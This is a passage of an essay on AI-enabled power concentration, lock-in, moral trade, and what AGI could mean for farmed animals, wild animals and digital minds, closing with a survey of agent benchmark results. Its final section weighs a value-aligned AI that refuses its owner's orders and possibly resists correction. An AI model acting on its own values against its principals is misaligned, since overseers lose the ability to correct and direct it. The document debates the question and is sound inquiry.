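Herd doubts that a secure ruler would give up the freedom to change his mind. Herd therefore expects the future to depend on what the ruler comes to believe over decades or centuries, not on what he believed when he took over. Even a ruler who halted moral progress might allow it again out of boredom or curiosity.

Everyday examples give this view some support. People who write wills and constitutions are mostly trying to bind their successors, and a ruler who expected to live forever would have no successors to bind. People who bind themselves, such as monks and married couples, usually have some way out.

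But the person in control would have a reason to restrict his own future orders for his own safety. An enemy might drug him, or tamper with his mind if he had uploaded it, so he would want his AI to ignore orders that weren't truly his. The simplest way for the AI to detect them would be to compare each order with what he valued when he set up the safeguard, but this would also block orders that reflected a sincere change in his values.

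Some people might also want certainty for its own sake. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, and a party loyalist who makes his loyalty irrevocable to prove its depth. Herd could reply that such people are rare, but they may be more common among those who fight for power.

A ruler who keeps an open mind could still do something permanent. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If settlements are easy to defend, whoever receives them may keep them for good. A ruler who later regretted the rules he had given the settlers might be unable to change them. Forethought also includes, among the central cases of lock-in, those where the people in power could change course at any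 time but never do. Herd's point about freedom doesn't rule these out. He accepts that flatterers and the habit of doubling down on bad decisions could keep a ruler's views loosely fixed in the short term.

### What division does to the odds

If one person's values could last that long, it seems safer to have more than one person in power. Suppose a share p of people have good values, and that n people, picked at random, hold power. Each has a chance of 1 − p of lacking good values, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one has good values is therefore

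1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result when one person in a thousand has good values and everyone in power gets an equal share of the world's resources.

| People in power | Chance that at least one has good values | Expected share of resources in good hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 9.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 | over 99.99 percent | 0.1 percent |

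The last column is the same in every row. With a single ruler, there is one chance in a thousand that someone good controls everything. With 10,000 rulers, about ten will be good, and together they will own a thousandth of everything. If twice the resources always do twice as much good, the two cases are equally valuable on average, and dividing power only makes the outcome nearly certain.

Dividing power among more people helps if the first resources that good people control achieve the most. For example, if the value of the future rises with the square root of the share of resources that good people control, its expected value is 0.1 percent of the best possible under a single ruler and about 3 percent under 10,000 rulers. Dividing power also helps if good people can trade with everybody else. It helps much less if the people in power have similar values, as they probably would after a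 coup by colleagues. If the 10,000 rulers fell into ten groups, and everyone within a group had the same values, there would be only a 1 percent chance that any of them were good.

If the 10,000 rulers decided everything by majority vote, the ten good ones would lose every vote on which they stood alone, so they would do worse than under a ruler picked by lottery. But majority voting helps where most people already have decent views. If 60 percent of people would close the pig farms, a single random ruler would have a 60 percent chance of closing them, while a random assembly of 101 people would have about a 98 percent chance of voting to do so. The evidence on attitudes suggests that pigs might gain from such an assembly, but there is much less reason to expect that fish would.

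### Altruists, rivals and the easily satisfied

*The value of moral diversity* reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that most people, whom it calls easygoers, care little about distant galaxies. Its model also includes a few altruists, called bodhisattvas after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, and a few rivals who want the distant galaxies for something else. After AI has transformed the economy, space is auctioned. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the altruists and rivals divide everything further away.

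The value of the future is then the altruists' share of those distant resources. If altruists make up a share p of people and rivals a share q, its average is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n]

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one person in power wants the distant galaxies. If altruists and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, a single ruler achieves 0.01 percent of the possible value on average. This average rises to 9 percent with 1,000 people in power and 43 percent with 10,000, then levels off at 50 percent as more people share power.

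Combining this with other models, the essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million. It suggests that the true figure is probably higher, because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. It also suggests that rulers would probably think better when equals argue with them, though most of that benefit would come from having ten to a hundred rulers rather than one.

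These numbers are uncertain. The essay's own estimate of how common altruists are ranges from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. The ceiling of 50 percent also depends entirely on rivals being as rare as altruists. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* instead gives a rough guess that if 1 in 10,000 people are altruists, they would be only about 1 in 1,000 of those who want resources without limit. The ceiling would then be 0.1 percent, and sharing power among more people would barely raise it.

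### Paying for better treatment

Moral trade can help good people achieve more than their share of resources would suggest, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Anna and Ben each rule half the world. Anna cares about pigs, while Ben farms a billion of them only because he likes bacon. Switching to pork grown from cells would be a nuisance for him, but he would do it for $10 billion. Anna would pay up to $500 billion to see the farms close. If they agree on $100 billion, Ben is $90 billion better off by his own reckoning, and Anna gets what she wanted for a fifth of what she would have paid.

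Forethought expects such bargains to become easier, because superintelligent agents could find them, arrange them with little effort and write contracts that nobody could break. A small minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, provided that this cost little. Trade works best between people who want different things. For example, two people who each want the universe to worship their own god have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.

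Bargaining could help animals even if nobody in power cared much about them. Suppose 10,000 rulers each value a dollar spent on animal welfare at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own monuments. Acting alone, none of them would spend anything on animals. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each gives up $1 and sees $10,000 go to animals, which he values as much as $10 spent on his monuments. In general, if each values the shared cause at a fraction m of his own project, each gains from the agreement once there are more than 1/m of them. A single ruler with the same feelings and all the money would give nothing. This is a strong argument for sharing power among ordinary people, since it doesn't require any of them to be unusually altruistic.

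The deal depends on a binding agreement, because each ruler would prefer the others to pay. *The value of moral diversity* also warns that smaller groups may make a deal they like better. Suppose the same rulers belonged to nations of 100, and each valued a dollar spent on his national monument at half a dollar spent on his own. A national deal would then be worth $50 to each ruler for every dollar he gave. The animals' deal is worth only $10, so the rulers would build national monuments. The animals' deal also gives the rulers no reason to help a fish that none of them cares about, even if all 10,000 take part.

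### Threats against animals

Anna's offer also gives Ben a reason to own more pigs. Even if he stopped liking bacon, he could fill new sheds with pigs so that she would pay him to empty the sheds. Something similar already happens with birds. In parts of Asia, Buddhists buy caged birds and free them to gain merit, and trappers catch wild birds to sell to these buyers. Many of the birds die. The buyers mean well, but the trappers would have no reason to catch those birds if nobody wanted to free them.

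Forethought distinguishes threats from honest trade by asking whether the person who pays would rather never have met the person they paid. Anna was glad of her first bargain with Ben. But if he threatens to mistreat animals he would otherwise have left alone, she must either pay him or let the animals suffer. Kind people are probably less willing to make threats, so over time they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

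A few threats, if carried out, could undo a great deal of good. Suppose 99 percent of all resources go into happy lives and 1 percent into torturing animals whose defenders refused to give in to a threat. If the same resources do 100 times as much harm when used for torture as they do good when used for happy lives, the total harm slightly outweighs the total good.

Anna could announce that she never gives in to threats, which should discourage Ben if he believes her. Tobias Baumann (2018) suggests designing AI systems to care strongly about some harmless extra thing, so that blackmailers would threaten that instead of anyone's welfare. Laws could ban threats, but a judge would have to decide whether Ben built his new sheds to extort Anna or just to farm, and Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to such laws or keep them. A sole ruler has nobody to blackmail, but also nobody who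 could offer him something in return for being kinder.

### Many owners of dangerous machines

Giving everyone an AI that could invent weapons is different from dividing wealth or votes. Herd opposes it so strongly that he would rather have a single ruler. He compares such an AI to a gun that could turn into a nuclear bomb, because its owner could use it to build a better AI. Other owners might use theirs to make viruses that attack particular groups, tiny assassin drones or ways of diverting asteroids, and whoever struck first might win. Defences would have to work against every such weapon. Preventing people from making these weapons would require close surveillance of every laboratory and computer, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the kind of power that dispersal was supposed to prevent.

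*The value of moral diversity* represents this danger by adding "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero. The table adds them to the earlier example at a rate of 1 in 100,000 people.

| People in power | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 10,000 | 43 percent | 39 percent |
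| 100,000 | 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 million | 50 percent | 0.002 percent |

According to the essay, it is fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and even with destroyers included, sharing power among about 10,000 people is preferable to giving it to one.

Cousin_it replies to Herd that defences improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure. Police drones can shoot down assassins' drones, and a weapon big enough to threaten the world is hard to hide from a government with a bigger AI. He also denies that mass killing has become easier for small groups, since only powerful states can build nuclear weapons and the Mongols killed a significant part of the world's population without them.

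The more people own such machines, the better the defences have to be. Suppose a million people own them, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of trying to destroy civilisation. That would mean one attempt a decade on average. If defences stop 99 percent of attempts, the chance that one succeeds within a century is about 10 percent, which matches the top of Herd's range for how often a single ruler would turn out very badly. With a billion owners and the same defences, one attempt would succeed every year on average. Cousin_it may be right about each of his examples, but with a very large number of owners he needs defences that almost never fail.

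His historical argument is stronger. Famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule, and famines on that scale stopped after independence. The economist Amartya Sen explained that a government facing elections and a free press risks losing power if it lets voters starve. But independence gave Indians votes rather than weapons. Similarly, many people could share decisions about one closely guarded AI without each owning a dangerous one, and Herd agrees that a small group under democratic direction would be much better than a lone ruler. Both men would prefer to build no such AI, or to build one with good values of its own.

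### The pets of a kind owner

In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the search for a kind enough master. The paper is about superintelligent machines, but its reasoning applies equally to a person who controls one. It relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her life at will. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. A superintelligence could likewise overrule humans whenever it chose. Sparrow concludes that people would be its pets, however well it treated them.

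Someone who judges a world only by how well its inhabitants' lives go will not find Sparrow's argument persuasive. Most hungry people would probably accept a benevolent ruler who fed them, and it would be hard to call them foolish. Sparrow can grant this and still say that they have lost something important, because they now depend on the ruler staying benevolent.

That worry would remain under lock-in, even if an AI could only ever enforce a good constitution. Nobody living under it would have to fear that it would act on a whim. But much like the descendants of Lewis's planners, they would be subject to people who wrote the constitution before they were born and whom they could never persuade to amend it.

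Dividing power among more masters would not be enough either. About 100,000 Russian nobles owned serfs shortly before the tsar abolished serfdom in 1861, yet each serf still had to obey his owner. On Pettit's view, sharing power makes the people under it free only if they can challenge and remove those who use it.

Pigs and dogs can't share power under any constitution. Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012) that this need not wrong them, because most animals have a strong interest in not suffering but no interest in freedom for its own sake. A dog with a good owner may lack nothing that matters to her. If he is right, humans have a complaint against a kind master that dogs don't have. But a dog whose owner turns cruel is in more danger than a person would be, because she can't report him and depends on somebody else to notice.

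## What would happen to farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds

Many people who work on AI expect that if it serves humans well, it will be good for animals too. In March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, spent a week debating the claim "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." In *AGI & Animals*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2026), asked voters to explain what they took "goes well" to mean. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, he had first proposed a claim about all "other sentient beings", but he narrowed it to animals so that the debate wouldn't be mainly about digital minds.

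EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* shows the final vote as an image rather than a count. One participant, Steven Rouk, saw "a bit of a majority" disagreeing. He noticed one cluster of people who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with a large gap where those who mostly agreed would have been.

These votes shouldn't be treated as probabilities. Michael Dickens, who thought there was about a 70 percent chance that AGI would go well for animals, wondered whether that put him in the exact middle of the scale. *Announcing*, the post that launched the debate, had defined "probably" as 70 percent. Jim Buhler voted "0% agree" but didn't believe the opposite either. The voters had also chosen to spend time on the question, and many care unusually strongly about animals, so the result is poor evidence of what experts or the public think.

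### Two ways to read the claim

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who voted near the middle, pointed out in Tremlett's thread that the claim has two readings. It could mean that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals, or only that a good outcome for humans predicts a good outcome for animals without causing it.

Wildeford was more hopeful about the second. If humans do well, the economy will probably grow enormously, and he thought a rich, increasingly digital society would probably move away from factory farming. But he feared that engineers would align AGI by having it imitate the human values of about 2025. The fate of animals would then depend on how human morality developed afterwards.

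An invented example shows how far apart the readings can be. Imagine 100 possible futures.

| | Farming ends | Farming continues |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do well | 40 futures | 10 futures |
| AI wipes out humanity | 50 futures | none |

Animal farming ends in 80 percent of the futures in which humans do well, so the prediction is fairly reliable. But saving humanity makes farming more likely to continue, because nobody farms animals once humans are gone. Buhler made this point in the thread when he objected to counting the end of farming as a benefit of AI safety. People who work to protect humanity from AI therefore can't assume that they are also helping farmed animals. This isn't an argument for letting humanity die out, which would kill billions of people and end any chance of humans helping wild animals.

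Participants disagreed partly because they meant different things by AGI "going well". Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, counted AGI as going well for humans if they ended up at least as well off as now. For animals he required a clear improvement and more good experiences than bad ones overall, and he put the chance of that at about 30 percent. Other participants thought that AGI would not have gone well for humans unless they had also become wiser, and that wiser humans would protect animals. On that definition, AGI that went well for humans would almost certainly go well for animals too, but this gives little reassurance because it leaves out every future in which humans are rich and comfortable but no wiser than today.

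### Whether technology would end farming

Optimists usually argue that AI will make cultivated meat cheap enough to drive farms out of business. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives AI that can transform the economy about an 80 percent chance of making cultivated meat affordable. But the robots, cheap equipment and knowledge of biology that made this possible would also lower the cost of ordinary meat, so the essay gives only a 40 percent chance that cultivated meat, or some other method that doesn't use living animals, would then take over most of the market. Together, these estimates imply a 32 percent chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. Bentham's Bulldog, whose post the essay answers, put the second figure at 70 percent, which would raise the overall chance to 56 percent.

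Price might hardly matter to people that rich. The essay gives the example of a millionaire who could eat meat from animals for a year for $10, or cultivated meat for $10.25. He would buy whichever he preferred, and many people prefer food that seems natural. Cultivated meat would also save more feed with some animals than with others. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow, so producing their flesh without the rest of the animal would save little. Cattle use far more of their feed on bones, movement and body heat. Cultivated meat might therefore replace beef before shrimp, although a kilogram of shrimp comes from many more animals than a kilogram of beef.

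Matt Reardon, whom the essay answers, is confident that animal farming would end. He thinks a civilisation able to settle space would have much better uses for matter and energy, and that keeping farms would take a pathological obsession with tradition. The essay replies that people already feed animals soybeans they could eat themselves. But a commenter who talks to many AI safety researchers said that most of them expect biological humans to become a small minority, somewhat like the Amish today, and that digital minds would have no use for pork.

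Until then, governments and shoppers could delay the change for longer than research does. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* expects them to be the main constraint if AI tools fulfil their promise in research. Some obstacles are getting smaller. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* notes that cultivated meat would be no solution for perhaps 2 billion people if it weren't halal, but that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved it in May 2025. Legal obstacles are growing, however, including bans in Italy and several American states.

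Suppose success requires five things: solving the science, building the factories, winning approval, defeating the bans and persuading shoppers. If each has an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is only 33 percent. They are probably not independent, because an AI that can redesign the food industry might also be good at persuading voters, although the farming industry could use the same AI to persuade them of the opposite.

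### Richer consumers and better-run farms

People have usually eaten more meat as their incomes have risen. Tremlett himself expected that, if AGI mostly raised productivity, animals would fare worse before they fared better. Another participant, Federica Monte, described how AI could make farms crueller by making them more efficient. A farmer who can detect a sick bird within minutes can crowd birds more closely without losing more of them to disease. Breeders could produce animals that feel pain but show no sign of it. Fully automated farms could raise trillions of fish or insects that no human ever sees.

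Wealth could also pay for better farms, because the cost of treating animals well would matter less to a richer society. If incomes rose a hundredfold, the $6 a year it costs to keep a hen out of a cage would be as easy to afford as 6 cents is now. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* presents this as a reason for some hope, since nobody's values would have to change. But it also notes that people already neglect many improvements that cost almost nothing, and more money wouldn't fix that.

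Erich Grunewald, who works on AI policy, suggested in Tremlett's thread that technology might harm animals before it benefits them. He thinks people's values towards animals have improved, but that technology has so far done more harm by making meat so cheap. He expects this to reverse at what he calls a crossover point, because meat from animals can't get much tastier, cheaper or more convenient, while the alternatives can still improve a lot. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which probably made many workers worse off before their descendants became much better off.

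How soon substitutes become cheaper than meat would greatly affect how many animals are killed. Suppose ordinary meat costs $5 and gets 1 percent cheaper each year, while an equally good substitute costs $50 and gets 10 percent cheaper each year. The substitute would become cheaper after about 24 years. If the number of land animals slaughtered kept growing at its 2024 rate, people would kill about 2.6 trillion of them in that time. If AI made ordinary meat 5 percent cheaper each year instead of 1 percent, the substitute would take about 43 years to become cheaper, and people would kill about 5.7 trillion land animals.

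Unlike the workers in Grunewald's comparison, farmed animals can't strike or vote for a share of the new wealth. And if someone locked in the values held before the crossover, the crossover might never happen.

### Wild animals on Earth

Wild animals, including an estimated quintillion or more insects and other small animals, outnumber farmed animals by millions to one. Tristan Katz therefore argued in the debate that the answer should depend mainly on wild animals. Buhler replied that numbers aren't enough, because the two groups may have different capacities for welfare and different lives. It also matters how much humans would change those lives. Closing every farm would end the suffering there, whereas even a very ambitious programme to help wild animals might reach only a small fraction of them.

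Most wild animals may have bad lives. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to breed. Most of the rest starve or get eaten within days. If such young animals can suffer, their suffering as they die could outweigh the pleasures of the few that grow up. Eckerström Liedholm thinks bad experiences probably outweigh good ones among wild animals as a whole, but he is very uncertain.

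Humans have occasionally helped wild animals on a large scale, usually for their own reasons. From 1978, European governments scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and the disease has almost disappeared from western Europe. The governments wanted to protect people and pets, but rabies is also a horrible way for a fox to die. It is much harder to say whether the programme helped animals overall, since healthy foxes eat voles, and fewer voles may mean more food for other animals. A superintelligence might be able to trace these effects and design something better, such as a way to limit births so that fewer animals starve.

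Advanced technology would help wild animals only if somebody wanted it to. Farmed animals might benefit if shoppers bought cultivated meat because they liked it, but nobody profits from helping wild animals. Eckerström Liedholm is pessimistic partly because people care even less about rats and flies than about farmed animals, and most ignore suffering that has natural causes. He also thinks that if AGI arrives within about 5 to 25 years, people's values will have little time to improve before someone builds them into it.

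People who are indifferent to wild animals could still help them by accident. In *AGI & Animals Symposium*, a discussion from the same week, one participant suggested that people who cared little for wild animals might limit the animals' spread and use the land for something else. Another participant in the debate expected economic growth to destroy habitats and so reduce suffering. Most conservationists would be appalled by these outcomes, which would be good for animals only if their lives are bad on balance, and nobody has established that.

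### Taking nature to other planets

Settling space could make all these effects much larger. The number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, but there is no obvious limit to how many planets people could fill with animals. Eckerström Liedholm argues that this makes an AI that serves humans and ignores animals especially dangerous from the viewpoint of anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering.

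People who settle space might take ecosystems with them to help maintain air and soil, or because they love nature. They are less likely to take farms, and one participant said nobody would take a herd of cows on a starship to make cheese.

A small chance of spreading wild animals to many planets could outweigh everything else. Suppose AGI that goes well for humans has a 50 percent chance of ending the suffering of Earth's wild animals, and a 1 percent chance of leading people to fill 1,000 planets with as much suffering each as Earth has. If Earth's suffering counts as one unit, the expected benefit is half a unit and the expected harm is 10 units. A participant called Jo_ reasoned similarly. Jo_ thought AGI would be good for animals in most scenarios, whether or not it was good for humans. But Jo_ put the chance that a rogue AI would spread animals to other planets at 0.1 percent or less,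 and thought an AI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to do so.

Jo_ held this conclusion tentatively and didn't propose to act on it. The 1 percent in the example is a guess, and if the true figure were one in 10,000, the expected harm would fall to a tenth of a unit and the conclusion would reverse. It seems more reasonable to treat the seeding of planets as something to prevent than as proof that good outcomes for humans are bad for animals.

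### Whether any forecast beats chance

Buhler thinks nobody should trust such estimates in either direction. He argues that many considerations could each reverse the answer, and that everyone has surely overlooked some of them. Even someone who knew them all would have to weigh them by intuition, and he sees little reason to expect intuition to do better than chance. He concludes that nobody's priorities should depend on whether AGI would be good for animals.

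A few overlooked considerations can make a forecast little better than chance. Suppose someone reasons perfectly about everything they know, but each consideration they have missed has an independent 30 percent chance of reversing the answer. They would be right 70 percent of the time if they missed one consideration, about 53 percent if they missed three, and only slightly more than 50 percent if they missed five.

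People usually learn how far to trust their judgement by checking their predictions against what happened, as a weather forecaster can the next day. Nobody can do that here, because nobody has seen a civilisation go through this transition. The estimates from the debate week also give little reason for confidence, since Eckerström Liedholm arrived at 30 percent and Dickens at 70 after both had thought hard about the same question.

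Buhler's argument is very strong against claims about the total welfare of all animals over millions of years, but much weaker against narrower claims. For these, most missing considerations would probably shift an estimate a little rather than reverse it. We also have good reason to think that hens suffer in cages, that people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, and that laws can change how farmers treat animals. A campaigner who wants to end the use of cages in the next decade can rely on these claims without knowing whether wild animals will live on other planets.

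### How digital minds could suffer unnoticed

The future could contain far more digital minds than animals, because software is easy to copy. This would also make it easy for one mistake to harm many minds. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a mind, each of which experiences a thousand days per calendar day. If a fault made every copy suffer and went unnoticed for one calendar day, they would together endure about 2.7 million years of suffering.

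People could cause the harm without malice. Alene, another participant in the March debate, imagined that people wanted to keep their dead dogs as apps on their phones. An AI trying to please them might copy a dog's brain 100,000 times and test the copies until one behaved properly. Some early versions might be in agony, and without vocal cords or paws they would have no way to show it. The customers would see only a happy dog. They would dislike the testing if they knew about it, but perhaps not enough to give up the product or the next upgrade.

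Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, thinks powerful beings will probably use large numbers of weaker ones. *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018) lists labour, scientific experiments, war games, revenge and threats against rivals as possible uses. He doesn't expect factory farms to last into the distant future, because they are inefficient. He worries more about systems in which suffering is useful. Animals seem to have evolved to be motivated heavily by pain, and designers might likewise find that punishment motivates workers more than reward.

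Whether digital minds would suffer depends partly on how easily developers can build minds that work without the capacity to suffer. If such minds work just as well, a designer with any goodwill would leave that capacity out. Anthis's later essay, *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), mentions another reason for hope. Most beings whose welfare matters may be able to look after themselves, and so could leave situations that were bad for them. But the essay also argues that there could be very many small, strange minds without political power, and that those who had always controlled them would have no need to bargain with them.

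The essay lists arguments for and against expecting a good future. Anthis gave each argument a weight, then combined the weights in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how Anthis's intuitions add up under different methods, not how likely each kind of future is. He says readers should be very sceptical of such figures.

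### Surveys and forecasts about digital minds

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about whether and when AI systems with subjective experience might exist. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that they would exist by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 percent. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 specialists, Caviola and Bradford Saad found a median estimate of a 20 percent chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2100.

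Nobody knows how to test these opinions, so expert agreement is weaker evidence here than it would be about, say, the price of computer chips. The answers about how people would treat digital minds are more useful. In Dreksler and Caviola's survey, more people supported protecting the welfare of such AI systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. This is a bad sign, because much broader sympathy for farmed animals has not kept them out of factory farms.

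Americans may prefer not to create such minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that 69 percent of American adults in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, and one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. A ban would prevent the mistreatment of digital minds if it worked, but regulators have no reliable way to tell which systems it should cover. A ban might also discourage companies from investigating whether their products were sentient.

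### Servants who enjoy serving

A designer could try to avoid the whole problem by building digital minds that love their work. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends this in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Slavery wrongs people because it makes them give up what they want for what someone else wants.
2. A robot that wants above all to do laundry gives up nothing by doing laundry.
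3. Before its makers designed it, there was nobody whose other wishes they could have taken away.
4. Making such a robot and letting it do our laundry therefore need not wrong it.

The third premise distinguishes the robot from a brainwashed person, who had a life and plans that somebody destroyed. The robot's love of laundry is as much its own as our love of sunshine, which we didn't choose either.

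Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reject this kind of design in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious space probe that is delighted to die on a research flight into the sun because its makers designed it to want this. If the probe's life matters as much as a human life, it is sacrificing far too much for the research, however happily it does so. They argue that designers should give such minds a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to find other values.

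The laundry robot is a harder case than the probe, because a long and happy life of folding shirts may be better than many human lives. Someone who judges by total welfare should welcome it, and so should someone whose priority is preventing severe suffering. A defender of rights will ask whether the robot could stop. Its owner could offer it a day off or a different job, but a robot designed to prefer laundry would decline, and its refusal would be weak evidence that it had considered the alternatives. The offer would still be worth making, because it would cost the owner little and would protect any robot whose makers had tried and failed to make it prefer laundry.

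The robot also might not really be happy. Suppose the mildly kind controller asks his AI for contented servants. It could give him minds that enjoy their work, machines that feel nothing, or minds that suffer but always smile. He couldn't tell them apart by watching, and if the suffering ones worked slightly faster, an AI he had told to maximise output might choose them. Petersen's argument applies only to servants who truly want to serve, so this controller couldn't rely on it.

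### Whether to widen moral concern first

In the March debate, Aidan Kankyoku asked whether, if AI will largely decide what happens to animals, people should work on animals' interests in particular or trust the usual efforts to align AI with humans. Anthis considered a similar choice in 2018 and tentatively preferred expanding humanity's moral circle to reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. This was mainly because he thought that the far future's expected value was close to zero, with a significant chance of a very bad outcome, and that very few people were working to widen moral concern.

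A hypothetical example shows why the first reason matters. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and that the future is then worth either +100 or −100. If a surviving humanity has a 55 percent chance of creating a good future, survival has an expected value of 10. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then gains 0.1, while raising the chance of a good future given survival by one point gains 1.8, or 18 times as much. If that chance is 95 percent instead, the first gain rises to 0.9 and the second stays at 1.8, which is only twice as much.

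The choice would then depend on which of the two is easier to change. Anthis considers this the best objection to his view. Researchers could solve a technical problem within a few years, while changing the values of billions of people could take generations. He also warns that bias affects both sides of this dispute, and he has a stake in it, since the institute he co-founded studies how to expand the moral circle.

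People who would secure survival first argue that extinction is permanent, while bad values can improve as long as somebody is alive to improve them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours similarly argued that civilisation should survive and keep its options open, because future people will have much more time to work out what is best. Anthis replies that this assumes its conclusion, because survival keeps terrible options open as well as good ones and is valuable only if people are likely to choose well.

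*Animals will be ok if humans are ok* gives some reasons to think animals would do well: people care about them emotionally, and even 1 percent of an extremely abundant world would be plenty for them. Several participants in the debate added that a superintelligence could offer wise advice, or that any honest process of reflection would lead people to take animals seriously. People have the same hopes for the mildly kind controller, and those hopes depend on his taking good advice before he makes a permanent mistake.

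Elif Özdemir noted an inconsistency in this optimism. AI safety researchers work on alignment because they don't assume that a more intelligent system will treat humans well. She argued that they should be equally reluctant to assume that more powerful humans will treat animals well. She also pointed out that early values can matter a great deal, since an Industrial Revolution that began in a society that cared about animals might have spared trillions of them.

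Trying to widen moral concern could do harm too. Eckerström Liedholm worries that campaigners might push developers towards an AI with ideal values when an obedient one would be much easier to build safely. An AI that gave full weight to every tiny animal might even treat humanity as negligible by comparison. He would prefer people to work with AI companies to include some concern for animals, and to support research on how wild animals live.

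The two sides are less opposed than a ranking of priorities suggests. Kankyoku put the chance that AGI would go well for animals at about 70 percent, and still wanted people to work on the remaining 30 percent. According to *Best of*, Tremlett's selection from the 18 posts written for the week, Kankyoku argues that even a 10 percent risk would be enough to include animal welfare in the work of making AI go well. Anyone relying on later reflection to correct today's values has as much reason as Anthis to stop people from filling other planets with animals before that reflection happens.

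## Whether AI systems would hold better values than the people who own them

Building some concern for animals into an AI helps a pig only if the AI acts on that concern when its owner wants something else. An obedient AI acts on its owner's values, good or bad, while a value-aligned AI acts on values its makers built in, which could be better or worse than the owner's.

### An order for a cheaper farm

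Suppose the mildly kind controller tells his AI to cut the price of pork by a tenth. The cheapest way is to keep sows in narrower crates and castrate piglets without pain relief. He hasn't asked for cruelty and would prefer not to know about it.

An obedient AI would build the farm if the controller ordered it to. It might first describe the pigs' crates to him, if its makers had designed it to volunteer bad news, but it would go ahead if he repeated the order. A value-aligned AI that cared about pigs would refuse, and might offer him pork grown from cells at the same price. But its makers might have given it the ordinary values of the 2020s, and it would see little wrong with a farm that most shoppers accept. The difference between an obedient AI and a value-aligned one would matter again if the controller came to regret his farms twenty years later.

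| Type of AI | He orders the crueller farm | Twenty years later, he orders all pig farms closed |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Builds it | Closes them |
| Value-aligned, cares about pigs | Refuses and suggests an alternative | Closes any that remain |
| Value-aligned, with ordinary present-day values | Builds it | May refuse, because people would miss their pork |

The best argument for obedience is that an owner can correct an obedient AI's mistakes as soon as he notices and cares. If an AI has the wrong values and can refuse correction, its mistakes could last forever. But if an obedient AI keeps pigs in crates for its owner, the pigs have to stay there until he changes his mind, and he may never do so.

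Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues in *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times) that AI doing exactly what people want would make mass cruelty more efficient. It would also leave fewer chances for a sympathetic worker to see something horrifying and object. He notes that large producers in the United States, Thailand and Norway have begun experimenting with AI systems that feed animals, monitor their growth or control their behaviour with sounds and electric shocks. Farms have needed workers willing to follow orders, as rulers have needed guards, and automation could remove both limits.

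A compromise would be an AI that obeys its owner except for a short list of things it will never do, such as torture animals. The owner couldn't be allowed to delete items from the list, or the AI would be fully obedient again, so whoever writes the list has to get it right. People also disagree about what belongs on it. In a discussion of *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a reader asked whether an AI told to buy a T-shirt, with instructions only about cost and fit, should avoid a company that uses child labour. Another reader predicted a substantial public backlash against this sort of social engineering.

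### What AI agents book for their customers

Current models can buy things for people, though they can't run a farm unaided. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who sounded enthusiastic and didn't mention animal welfare. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral.

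Across the 13 situations, an average of 65 percent of the options were harmless to animals, so a model that chose at random would have scored 65 percent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 64.7 percent. The other nine scored between 19 and 40 percent.

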